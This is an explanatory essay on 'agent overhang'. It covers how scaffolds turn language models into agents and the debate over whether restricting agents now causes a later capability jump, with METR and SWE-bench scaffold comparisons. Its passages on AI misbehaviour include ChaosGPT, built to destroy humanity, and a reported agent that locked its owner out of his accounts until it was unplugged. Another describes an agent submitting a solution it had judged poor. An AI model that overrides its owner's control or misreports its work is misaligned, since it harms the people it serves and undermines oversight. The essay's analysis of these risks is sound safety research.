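# Agent overhang: whether restricting AI agents now causes a larger jump in capability later

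## Language models, agents and the idea of an overhang

Agent overhang is the gap between what existing AI models do as agents today and what they could do after a small further investment in making them agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the term in April 2023 in *On AutoGPT*. In the preceding weeks, programmers had begun to wrap GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that March, in software that let it work towards a goal by itself. The best known of these programs, AutoGPT, had already climbed to the top of the code-sharing site GitHub. Mowshowitz welcomed the experiments because he thought holding them back would only make capable agents arrive more suddenly later.

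### What a language model does alone

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude are examples. The model receives a piece of text, called the prompt, generates a continuation piece by piece, and then stops. It keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so any earlier exchange that matters has to be included in the new prompt, and prompts have a maximum length. The model also does not act on anything outside the text. It can produce the words "search for headphone reviews", but no search takes place, because nothing links those words to a search engine.

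In ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, the user makes up for much of what the language model lacks by reading each answer and typing the next prompt in light of it. The technology site Lifehacker contrasted this back-and-forth with AutoGPT, which takes a single opening request. Someone who wants a market survey from a bare language model has to decide what to ask first, look up the current prices, paste them in, notice that one product is missing and ask again. Zvi made the same point more generally, writing that models like GPT-4 have no goals in their basic form and are not agents, but that people can turn them into agents by wrapping code around them.

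### What a scaffold adds

An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, carrying them out with tools and reading the results. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, memory and tools and runs the loop of steps.

Most of a scaffold is ordinary software. In April 2023, Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* described a scaffold as a conventional program, with devices such as loops and functions, that asks the model a series of questions, each based on the last answer. The investor Yohei Nakajima wrote BabyAGI in the same weeks as AutoGPT appeared, and stripped it down to 105 lines of code. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, said in the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that her team took a language model and wrote "a small amount of code" to make it more like an agent.

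Lilian Weng's *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023) sorts the additions into planning, memory and tool use, with the language model as the controller. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) gives a narrower description, listing five properties of AutoGPT-style agents: they receive only high-level goals at the start, write out their reasoning at every step, learn to use new tools from short instructions and a few examples, have long-term memory, and need little adapting to a new task.

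### One loop, step by step

Lifehacker reported on a user who wanted to find the best headphones on the market and gave AutoGPT four goals: research the headphones currently on sale; list the top five with their pros and cons; add the prices and save the analysis; and terminate. A run on these goals with the spring 2023 version of AutoGPT goes roughly as follows.

The scaffold first writes a prompt for the model, which Weng reproduces. It begins with the agent's name and role, both chosen by the user, and an instruction to make decisions without asking for help. Next come the goals and some constraints, including a warning that short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the agent should save important information to files immediately. The prompt then lists twenty commands, including searching Google, opening a website with a question about it, writing to a file, starting a helper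 agent and declaring the task complete. It ends with a form for the reply, which has fields for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism, a short summary for the user, and a single command with its arguments.

The model fills in the form. Its plan serves as the task list. For the headphones, the plan might be to find recent reviews, choose five products, look up each price and write the comparison to a file. The command might be a Google search for "best headphones 2023". The reply is only text, so the scaffold has to extract the command from it. By default, the scaffold then shows the command to the user, who can approve it, approve a whole series in advance, stop the program or type in a comment. The project's documentation, *Auto-GPT* by Significant Gravitas (the developer's pseudonym), also describes a "continuous mode" that skips the approval, and advises against using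 it.

Once the user agrees, the scaffold runs the search without the model, and the results come back as more text. The scaffold then saves the model's reply and the results together in its memory, which by default is a file on the user's computer but can instead be a vector database. Weng explains that such a database stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the program can later fetch the passages closest in subject to the current task, even if the wording differs.

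For the next turn, the scaffold builds a new prompt by pasting together the standing instructions, material from memory, the recent exchange and a request to choose the next command. This can cause bugs. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer who ran the prompts through GPT-4 by hand noticed that the scaffold seemed to include each reply in the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history.

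With the search results now in its prompt, the model might choose to open one of the reviews and attach a question, such as which headphones the reviewer recommends and at what price. The browsing tool returns an answer drawn from the page's text, not the page itself. That answer can contain no useful information. In a log published in *Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023), the tool opened a food website and returned a message that the text gave no information on finding a simple and healthy recipe. Such an answer still goes into the next prompt, and the model has to choose a command in response. For the headphones, the loop repeats several more times, through other reviews and price lists, until the model chooses the command that writes the file and then the one that ends the run. Lifehacker's user got a plain text file that ranked the headphones and listed their prices, strengths and weaknesses.

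Scaffolds differ in how they divide the work between the model and the program. In AutoGPT, the task list is part of the plan, and the model rewrites it at every turn. BabyAGI keeps the list in the program. According to Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023), it sends the model one task and the overall objective, stores the result, creates new tasks based on that result and reorders the list. Nakajima modeled BabyAGI on his own working day, in which he starts on the first item in the morning, adds others as they come up and reorders them all at night.

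Later agents still use the basic cycle of both programs. *BountyBench* (2025) tests AI systems on cybersecurity tasks. Its own agents act on the basis of their memory, execute the action, update the memory with what they observe, and repeat until they submit an answer. Their reply format also looks familiar, with fields for reflection, plan, thought, log and command. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the agent retrieves relevant memories before it responds and decides afterwards what to store.

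### Three ways to make an agent better

Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, wanted an agent to do market research on waterproof shoes, but the model went off topic to shoelaces, according to Fast Company Middle East. There are three places to look for a remedy.

One option is to keep the scaffold and replace GPT-4 with a stronger successor, hoping that a model that understands text better in general will also stay on the shoe task. Such comparisons are easy to set up because a scaffold mostly needs a model that accepts a prompt and replies in the right form. Yang and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and the open model Vicuna) in AutoGPT on errands in a simulated online shop and chores in a simulated household.

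Another is post-training, which is further training done after a model's main training run, for example to make it follow instructions or complete long tasks. A developer might have the model attempt thousands of product surveys and, after each batch, adjust the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of replies that led to a finished survey more likely. Toolformer, a 2023 project that Weng discusses, used additional training to teach a language model when and how to call outside tools.

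The last is a better scaffold, which leaves the model unchanged. The program could compare each proposed task with the original goal and reject irrelevant ones, such as the task about shoelaces, or it could detect when the same command comes up three times in a row. Yang and colleagues changed AutoGPT so that at each decision the scaffold got suggestions from a small model trained for the task and added them to the prompt, with a note that the main model should use its own judgement. AutoGPT also started helper agents without giving them its earlier results, so the developer on OpenAI's forum added a slot for passing those along.

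Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, scaffolds or further training. The word implies that the model already has the ability, which is a fair description when only the prompt changes. A little post-training may also bring out skills that the main training run had already produced, but a great deal may add new ones, and nobody has a sharp line between the two. This is why agent overhang is defined in terms of a *small* further investment. Without that word, almost any future progress would count as ability that today's models already have.

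### From compute overhang to agent overhang

Writers on AI used "overhang" for computing power before anyone applied it to agents. A compute overhang arises when a halt to large training runs leaves computing power unused, which allows a sudden catch-up when the halt ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a more exact definition, in which the size of an overhang depends on how far the leading AI developers could advance their systems at short notice if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by putting more computing power into training.

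We can therefore measure the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and some years later the largest developers have enough chips for a run of 10²⁸. The overhang is then a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. If the largest affordable run grows by a factor *g* each year and a cap holds training at its starting level for *t* years, the overhang is *g*ᵗ. With fourfold annual growth and a three-year cap, the overhang is a factor of 64.

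Agent overhang applies the same idea to models' unused ability to work as agents. The chips are in use and the models keep improving, but using this ability still requires building scaffolds and doing some additional post-training, which take comparatively few resources. There is no agreed unit for measuring the overhang, but the length or difficulty of the tasks that agents complete can serve as a proxy.

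"Restricting agents" could mean a range of measures. For example, researchers could choose not to publish their scaffolds. Companies could block agent programs from using their models or leave long tasks out of post-training. Governments could pass laws against building or using agents.

People use "overhang" to mean three different things, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose agents receive a score out of 100 on a fixed set of office tasks, and the underlying models improve at the same pace with or without a restriction.

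| | Agents in practice | Same models after a small further investment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| In two years, no restriction | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| In two years, agents restricted throughout | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Three months after the restriction ends | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The unused ability that the definition of agent overhang refers to is today's 10-point gap. The gap exists because people have not yet done the work to close it, not because of any rule.

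The extra gap is the part of the gap that a restriction would create. If the gap is 50 points after two years under the restriction, and 15 of those points would have been there anyway, the restriction accounts for 35. That figure depends on how agents would have fared without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

The jump is the rapid rise in capability as the gap closes, in this case 40 points in three months. Few people would call the same rise a jump if it took four years. A wide gap does not guarantee a jump. AI Impacts points out that a cap on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up with where they would have been. A restriction on agents that lasted indefinitely, and that nobody evaded, would leave the gap open without causing a jump. Agents can also improve suddenly without an overhang,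 when developers plug a much stronger new model into scaffolds they already have.

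## The argument that holding agents back stores up a jump

Soon after AutoGPT appeared, someone used it to make ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause mayhem and destroy humanity. Some people who worried about AI were appalled, and one commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from April 2023, wanted the person responsible prosecuted. Zvi, however, thought it was good that these programs had arrived early. He had already argued this in "Agents of Change", an issue of his newsletter, and a commenter on the forum thread *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* found the argument compelling. By the time he wrote *On AutoGPT*, he was more confident in it, both for smaller risks such as malware and for threats to human survival.

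### Plan A and Plan B

Zvi uses "Plan A" to mean keeping AI systems from being agents at all, and he could see its appeal. A much later language model might be far better than any human at many tasks but still only answer questions. People could ask it how to build safe fusion plants, or how to make humans smarter, and it would give its best answer without steering events towards a goal. With that help, they might work out how to build agents properly.

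He had two doubts about this, one of them technical. A model that learns to predict human writing has to learn a lot about how people pursue goals, and it might start behaving like an agent during training, before anyone writes a scaffold. He did not know whether this would happen, or at what stage.

His other doubt was about people, since anyone with access to a model could build a scaffold for it, and many were trying to in the spring of 2023. Some of them would deliberately choose the worst possible instructions, as ChaosGPT had shown. A reader replying to Zvi on the forum LessWrong reported that the most common trial task in AutoGPT's voice chat was "make paperclips", a joke about the thought experiment in which an AI system destroys the world to make more paperclips.

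Zvi also expected financial incentives to encourage work on agents. The writer Sarah Constantin had argued that dangerous agents would not arrive in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. She thought they would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in how the system understands the world, and that the financial incentive to solve those problems was not very strong. Zvi allowed that the problems might be harder than he thought, but he could not imagine a lack of payoff for solving them. He wrote that if agents came late, it would be because the solution was hard to find rather than because nobody had looked.

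Plan B is therefore to start with current AI systems if people are going to turn AI systems into agents anyway. Agents would then grow stronger gradually, and society would get "fire alarms", incidents frightening enough to make people act, while there is still time to correct mistakes. Zvi wanted experiments at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do. One idea was to put an agent into an online game, tell it to collect as much gold as possible, and see whether it took over the game's world without being told to. He conceded that this would not be entirely safe with a stronger model, since an agent that talks to human players could gain influence outside the game.

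A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* argued that the first disaster from such agents might be survivable, because AutoGPT sends each of its prompts to OpenAI. If a later version broke into a cluster of computers, or tricked a company's IT staff by email, OpenAI could stop it by refusing its requests. Governments would be alarmed, but there would have been no catastrophe. The commenter did not extend this argument to agents that run on openly available models, because no single company can switch those off.

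Nearly three years later, Zvi applied the same reasoning to a real case in *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), which describes a social network where AI agents post to one another. Many of the agents used a scaffold called OpenClaw, and some owners had given their agents access to private accounts and data. In one widely shared story, an owner told his agent to save the environment. The agent filled the site with repetitive appeals to conserve water, locked him out of his accounts, and stopped only when a friend unplugged the small computer it was running on. Zvi guessed that the affair had begun as a joke and got out of hand. He still thought it lucky that people were seeing such things while agents were mostly harmless.

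The episode is a fair example of a fire alarm in practice, and the facts are unclear. Kat Woods, who publicised the story, collected evidence for and against its being a hoax, and could not get an answer from the owner. She took the episode as one more reason to pause AI development. Others dismissed everything on the site as role-play.

### Billions for models, millions for agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the subject in July 2023, when the evaluation group he had helped start, which later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about what agents could do. The information would help AI developers and governments prepare, but it might also help people build better agents. Christiano thought this risk was smaller than many of his colleagues feared, partly because of an overhang.

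Christiano's version of the argument is about spending. AI companies were putting billions of dollars into larger language models. If they put only millions into turning those models into agents, and agents matter a good deal for what AI can do overall, many cheap improvements would go unused. Christiano called these "dry tinder". Once agents looked valuable enough, spending would rise quickly and developers would make all the easy improvements in a short time. Spending more at the start would use up some of those improvements sooner and slow later progress, because only the harder ones would be left. Christiano called the time regained through this slowdown "clawback", and guessed that it was about half of the time lost to faster early progress.

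An overhang can build up through neglect alone, without any ban. A restriction would have the same effect, and could make the overhang worse by holding spending down even after companies had noticed what agents were worth.

Getting back only part of the lost time can still be worthwhile if time is more useful later, as Christiano believed it is. Once AI systems are powerful, researchers can study failures in systems much like the ones they worry about, instead of guessing from weak ones. Governments respond mainly to what AI can already do, so he expected a day of policy work to achieve far more when capable systems exist than a few years earlier.

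He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on net, though this rested partly on a separate belief that agents made from readable steps are safer than larger models of equal ability. He also thought better agents would draw more money into AI as a whole, leaving less time to prepare. He would hesitate to accelerate agents deliberately, and he strongly discouraged others from doing so to improve safety, since commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He suspected, too, that technical factors would strongly affect whether agents succeeded, whatever anyone spent. If that is right, the overhang is smaller than the comparison of billions with millions suggests.

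One reply to Christiano distinguished experiments that will happen with or without careful researchers from those that would not otherwise happen, a distinction that Zvi's essay leaves unclear. If the public is going to build something like ChaosGPT within days of a model's release, testing a similar agent first under controlled conditions is clearly an improvement. Building a better ChaosGPT than the public would have managed, or building it much sooner, is not obviously an improvement. The prospect that people will build agents anyway is therefore a good reason to run experiments that would have happened regardless, but a poor reason to add new ones.

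### The same gap and the opposite conclusion

Jeffrey Ladish's *The Agency Overhang* (2023) came out in the same month as *On AutoGPT*. Ladish agreed that there was a gap and that it would be dangerous for it to close quickly. But he wrote that rushing to build agents "would just make us less safe."

Ladish used "agency" to mean the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. GPT-4 could already beat people at many tasks that take a human a short time, but it could do very little of this longer work. His idea was broader than agent overhang as defined above, because he compared long-term planning with everything a model does well at short range and did not require the remaining investment to be small. Better scaffolds, new training methods or a different model design might close the gap, either over weeks or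 months or during a single training run. He feared that people would have grown used to harmless systems and would not see how near the dangerous ones were.

A future GPT-5 might therefore appear to pose little risk in safety tests of the model alone, but prove dangerous once somebody plugged it into a powerful scaffold. Ladish also raised the possibility of a model that writes better scaffolds for itself. This would not need a large data centre, so limits on computing power would not cover it. While writing the post, he found online that people were already trying this with AutoGPT. He did not expect them to get far, because agents were still much worse programmers than humans.

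Ladish's remedy was to stop training more powerful models and study the existing ones. Experiments on agents would begin with GPT-3, under tight security, and researchers would not publish what their agents could do. They would move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only after showing that they understood how the weaker agents formed their goals. Meanwhile, AI companies would stop outsiders from fine-tuning models to work in scaffolds, and would not do so themselves until they could do it carefully. Ladish thought it "really dumb" that any member of the public could run an open-ended agent. One reader added that the overhang was already a reason to worry but did not justify releasing agents into the world.

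Ladish and Zvi both want people to learn from weak agents before strong ones exist, but they disagree about whether an agent built on GPT-4 counts as weak. Zvi called AutoGPT harmless for now, while Ladish considered it dangerous to give more agency to any system as capable as GPT-4. The evidence favours Zvi on GPT-4. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* drew a prediction that the internet would be full of self-directed bots within a year, and a reader who returned to the thread later noted that this had not obviously happened. This doesn't settle Ladish's worry about what a stronger model could do inside a good scaffold.

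The pause Ladish proposed could itself build up a compute overhang, and so end in a jump in the capability of the models themselves. He proposed scaling up slowly afterwards, but the companies would have to keep to that slow pace when they had the most to gain by breaking it.

Christiano comes close to this position. He wrote that if someone told him existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, by far the most important thing would be to notice the overhang and slow progress beyond GPT-4. But he thought the overhang was moderate, so he was relaxed about progress on agents.

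*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024), another forum post, goes further than any of the three and suggests both speeding up research on agents and slowing the development of models that plan and forecast. It argues that an early agent without help would be clumsy and about as influential as a person with little power or knowledge of the world. If excellent planning models already exist, however, the same agent can consult them, so the post concludes that agents should arrive before those models become much better.

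A reader objected that you cannot lead the way towards dangerous AI and expect everyone else to stop when you do. The proposal also claims that researchers will build agents whatever anyone says, because they love making things, yet asks the same field to slow down its most profitable products. Anyone with enough influence to achieve that might also be able to get agents restricted.

### Five premises

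Written out in steps, the case against restricting agents goes like this:

1. Today's language models have unused ability to work as agents.
2. People will build agent tools sooner or later, whatever anyone restricts now.
3. The underlying models keep improving while the restriction lasts.
4. When the restriction ends or breaks down, agents catch up with the models quickly.
5. A quick rise in what agents can do is worse than a gradual rise to the same level.

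Therefore restricting agents now makes things worse later.

| Premise | Zvi | Christiano | Ladish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused ability | Accepts it, and expects large gains from better scaffolds | Depends on it | Accepts it, with a broader gap in mind |
| 2. Built anyway | Depends on it most of all | Accepts it; researchers are already at work | Agrees that people are trying, but wants companies to limit them |
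| 3. Models improve | Takes it for granted | Mostly takes it for granted | Wants to make it false by pausing training |
| 4. Quick catch-up | Depends on it | Depends on it | Thinks it a serious risk |
| 5. Quick is worse | Depends on it | Accepts it, because time later is worth more | Accepts it |

Premise 1 had little direct support in April 2023. Zvi wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing, apart from some reports that it was useful for market research. He was confident because nobody had yet tried many of the obvious fixes, such as a check for endless loops. Others found the agents harder to fix than they had expected. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* had spent several days with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and could not get them to write a series of blog posts from a list without drifting off the subject. The same model had seemed coherent in ordinary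 chats, but the commenter realised how much of that coherence had come from a human giving hints and asking for rewrites. If replacing that human takes a better model, GPT-4 had little unused ability to release.

Zvi's argument can still hold despite this, because it depends on the models that exist when the restriction ends having a lot of unused ability. Whether GPT-4 had any matters much less. In the invented example of the office tasks, the gap was only 10 points today but 50 after two years of restriction, because agents were still at 30 while the improved models could have reached 80. Christiano's version is more vulnerable, since it depends on easy improvements being available now.

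Premise 2 needs careful wording because the argument works only if a restriction slows agents for some years and then fails. If people will build capable agents at full speed despite the restriction, no extra gap can form. A restriction that holds forever causes no jump either.

Zvi argued that Plan A would fail because people had already been asked, in effect, not to build agents and had built them anyway. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought this was "really bad reasoning", because AutoGPT was the only sign that people would not refrain, and if it had not existed, then by the same logic Plan A would have been a success. The commenter also thought nobody had asked very seriously, describing the pushback from AI safety researchers as lacklustre and seeing nobody in AI governance calling for a ban.

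The criticism is right about how little anyone had tried, but it does less to undermine the prediction. A request has to persuade every programmer who might have the idea, and many people were having it. Christiano pointed out that several people had independently found the trick of getting a model to reason in steps within two months of GPT-3's release, and that developers had likewise explored tools such as AutoGPT more than once before the tools worked well. A law, or a rule that the model companies enforce, might hold people back where a request would not. A reader of *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* offered cloning as the precedent, writing that geneticists would presumably enjoy making clones too, yet there is a noticeable lack of them. The comparison is weak for scaffolds, since BabyAGI took only 105 lines of code, but stronger for work that only a large AI company can do, such as extensive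 post-training. Premise 2 is also the one that Zvi's argument most depends on.

The size of the later jump depends on premise 3. Suppose a government restricted agents and also stopped the training of stronger models, as Ladish would like. In the office example, agents would stay at 30 points, and a small investment after the restriction ended would take them to 40 at most, a jump of 10 points. In the original example, they jumped 40 points, from 30 to 70, and closed most of the 50-point gap. The argument therefore counts against restricting agents while models keep improving, but is much weaker against slowing both together.

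The catch-up in premise 4 could be slow even if the first three premises are true. A model may have plenty of unused ability that takes years to bring out, because every industry needs its own tools, data and tests. Christiano expected general inventions like AutoGPT to matter less than tedious work on products for particular fields. If money cannot speed up that work much, agents would return gradually after a restriction, and the restriction would have delayed them without causing a large jump. Zvi thought several big steps in capability were likely as the parts of an agent improved. An agent splits a job into subtasks until each is small enough for the model to do, so once it can handle larger subtasks reliably, it can combine those into larger ones again.

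Zvi's own forecasts undermine premise 5. In the same essay in which he hoped for fire alarms, he predicted that evaluators testing models at the level of GPT-5 would find abilities that everyone had previously agreed should rule out a release. The company would then announce some safeguards, move the threshold and release the model anyway. If people respond to alarms like that, a gradual rise in capability will lead to few corrections, even if it sets off many alarms. As a partial remedy, Zvi suggested naming the alarm beforehand. The software entrepreneur Amjad Masad had proposed that the ultimate test of an agent is whether it can make money, and Zvi asked whether anyone would commit in advance to start worrying if an agent passed.

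Weak agents can also be reassuring. After watching ChaosGPT wander around its goal without making progress, one commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* was less worried about GPT-4 and the larger models that would follow it. But a commenter on *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* thought this was the ideal time to use the same program to show the public how easily someone could build an agent that pursued such a goal, since the model was still too dumb to succeed. If most of the public were reassured, early agents would provide little of the preparation that Plan B counts on, even if premises 1 to 4 were all true.

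The conclusion does not quite follow even from all five premises together, because a restriction also gives people some years with weaker agents than they would otherwise have had, which they could use for research or for passing laws. The restriction makes things worse only if the harm from a sudden arrival is greater than the value of that time. Christiano weighs the two, which Zvi does not, and ends up much less sure that faster progress on agents is good.

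## How much a better scaffold adds to the same model

Premise 1 is that today's language models have unused ability to work as agents. Researchers can test much of this premise by keeping the model the same, changing the scaffold, and counting how many more tasks the agent completes. A large gain for little money would suggest that the ability was already there. Many groups have run such comparisons since 2023, and their results range from no measurable gain to a score ten times higher.

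### Gains counted in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses how many times more computing power a developer would have to put into training to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

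1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the technique.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same *C*, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a developer would need to reach *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

Toolformer trained a language model to call outside tools. The original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Matching Toolformer without tools would therefore take more than 20 times the original model's training compute. This is a lower bound because no model without tools scored exactly the same. In translation, Toolformer did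 no better than the original model despite having a translation tool, so the multiple there was 1.

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some were equivalent to more than 20 times. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from figures in other papers, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized their findings as an improvement worth about five times the training resources, for less than 1% of the cost.

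That summary mostly covers techniques other than agent scaffolds, such as putting solved examples in the prompt, training on cleaner data, and using another model to rate a hundred candidate answers. LATS was the only scaffold with enough data to estimate a gain. It explores a tree of possible actions, tries some of them out (by running code it has written, for instance), and uses the results to choose which branch to follow. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much training compute, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in that compute.

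LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. The extra compute matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, but hardly at all to someone who wants to show once that a model can do something dangerous. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on a set of research questions, but they based the trend on only two data points and called the figure very uncertain.

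Training compute is also not a usable unit for many of the things agents do. In 2023, scaffolds enabled language models to play Minecraft and operate laboratory robots. A bare model cannot do either, however much compute went into its training, so there is no *C′* to estimate. Measuring gains in training compute therefore leaves out some of the largest changes that scaffolds brought about.

### METR's own experiments

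In March 2024, METR published what Davidson and colleagues had lacked, an experiment designed for the purpose. The team built four scaffolds, which roughly followed the development of its own agents over the previous year:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code.
- The chat scaffold did the same through OpenAI's message format and its built-in way of calling tools.
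- The third scaffold added tools for web browsing, editing files, looking at images and structured reasoning.
- The last one also had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

METR tested these on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop any of its agents. Some tasks were repairing a faulty server, building a small web service or solving programming puzzles. Others were answering difficult science questions with web access, or making rough numerical estimates without it. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and by that point extra tokens had stopped helping.

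Before post-training, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. That increase was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's improvements then raised the score to 38%, but this eight-point gain was not statistically significant. Both scores had error bars of six points either way, so the true gain might have been close to zero or well above eight.

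AutoGPT did worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, and so did an off-the-shelf version of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. People who judged GPT-4 by AutoGPT in 2023 therefore underestimated it, but the remedy was a simpler program. METR's team tried a fair number of the obvious fixes and gained little. These results weaken Zvi's case for expecting large gains, which was that nobody had yet tried those fixes.

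The study could overstate or understate the differences between agents. METR kept some groups of tasks only if an agent had shown some success on them, which may exaggerate the differences. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, so the 5% is probably too low. On the other hand, METR could train GPT-4 further only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. It did not test LATS, the scaffold with the largest estimate in the 2023 survey, because LATS needs several attempts at a task with feedback after each, and METR's tasks allowed only one.

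METR returned to the question in February 2026, when the obvious objection was that companies had built far better scaffolds than METR's. Anthropic had Claude Code and OpenAI had Codex, both commercial programs for writing software. METR measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. It compared Claude Code with a scaffold called ReAct, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in both, and Codex with a scaffold called Triframe, running GPT-5 in both. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

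Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, performed significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. To test how much of the difference could be due to chance, METR randomly resampled its data many times and recalculated the results each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. A better explanation than the token limit is that both products are designed for a person who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The Codex test also used ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version trained for Codex, although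 METR doubted that the Codex version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

Both products were compared with decent scaffolds. Early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each model was already in the more suitable of METR's two scaffolds. The experiment doesn't measure how much worse either model would do in a bad scaffold.

### The same model on software bugs

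Some of the largest gains from better scaffolds appear on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports in public software projects. The agent gets the report and the code and must fix the bug, and hidden tests check the fix. Many teams have entered agents built on the same few models, so the results include many unplanned comparisons of different scaffolds on the same model.

GPT-4 shows the largest gain. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 fixed 2.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text for the prompt, and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that anyone assessing a model's risks has to allow for improvements that outsiders might add.

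Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has an even wider range, at about 30 percentage points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews public results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 bugs that people checked for fairness. The model fixed between 168 and 317 of them across nine scaffolds. For models with results on at least two scaffolds, the typical difference between the best and worst scaffold was 78 bugs. For scaffolds used with several models, the typical difference between the best and worst model was 60.

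The scaffolds were not assigned at random, and the better ones may have come from teams that worked harder. Part of the range in scores may also come from the model, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the leaderboard's labels are inconsistent about dates. The entries from the software company EPAM still suggest that the scaffold matters. Its scaffold, labelled with the same model each time, scored 198, then 277, then 314 over successive updates.

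The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, tracked the same benchmark over time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compared the strongest model of each period in a minimal ReAct loop with the best agent built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the success rate by almost 40%. Until then, even the newest model in the minimal loop had not caught up with the best agent of the previous generation. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolds had begun to matter less, the benchmark was running out of difficult bugs, or scaffold builders needed time to adapt to new models.

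More recent models still gain something from a better scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a harder set of software tasks, once in Codex and once in a program that offers only a command line. The largest model scored about 4 points higher in Codex and the smallest almost 15 points higher, so the smallest model in Codex beat the largest model in the command-line program.

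| Model | Tasks | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (METR) | 195 mixed tasks | 30% (basic loop) | 38% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% (early retrieval program) | 28.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% (lowest of nine) | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (Center for AI Safety) | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% (command line only) | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (Center for AI Safety) | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% (command line only) | 52.1% |

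Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the scaffolds they start with. METR started with a working loop and gained little by improving it, while OpenAI's comparison starts with a program so limited that almost any proper agent would have beaten it. Replacing a bad scaffold with an adequate one improves results a lot, and it has become very easy. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line scaffold about as long as BabyAGI, had fixed 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a newer model. That is slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed in the best of nine scaffolds.

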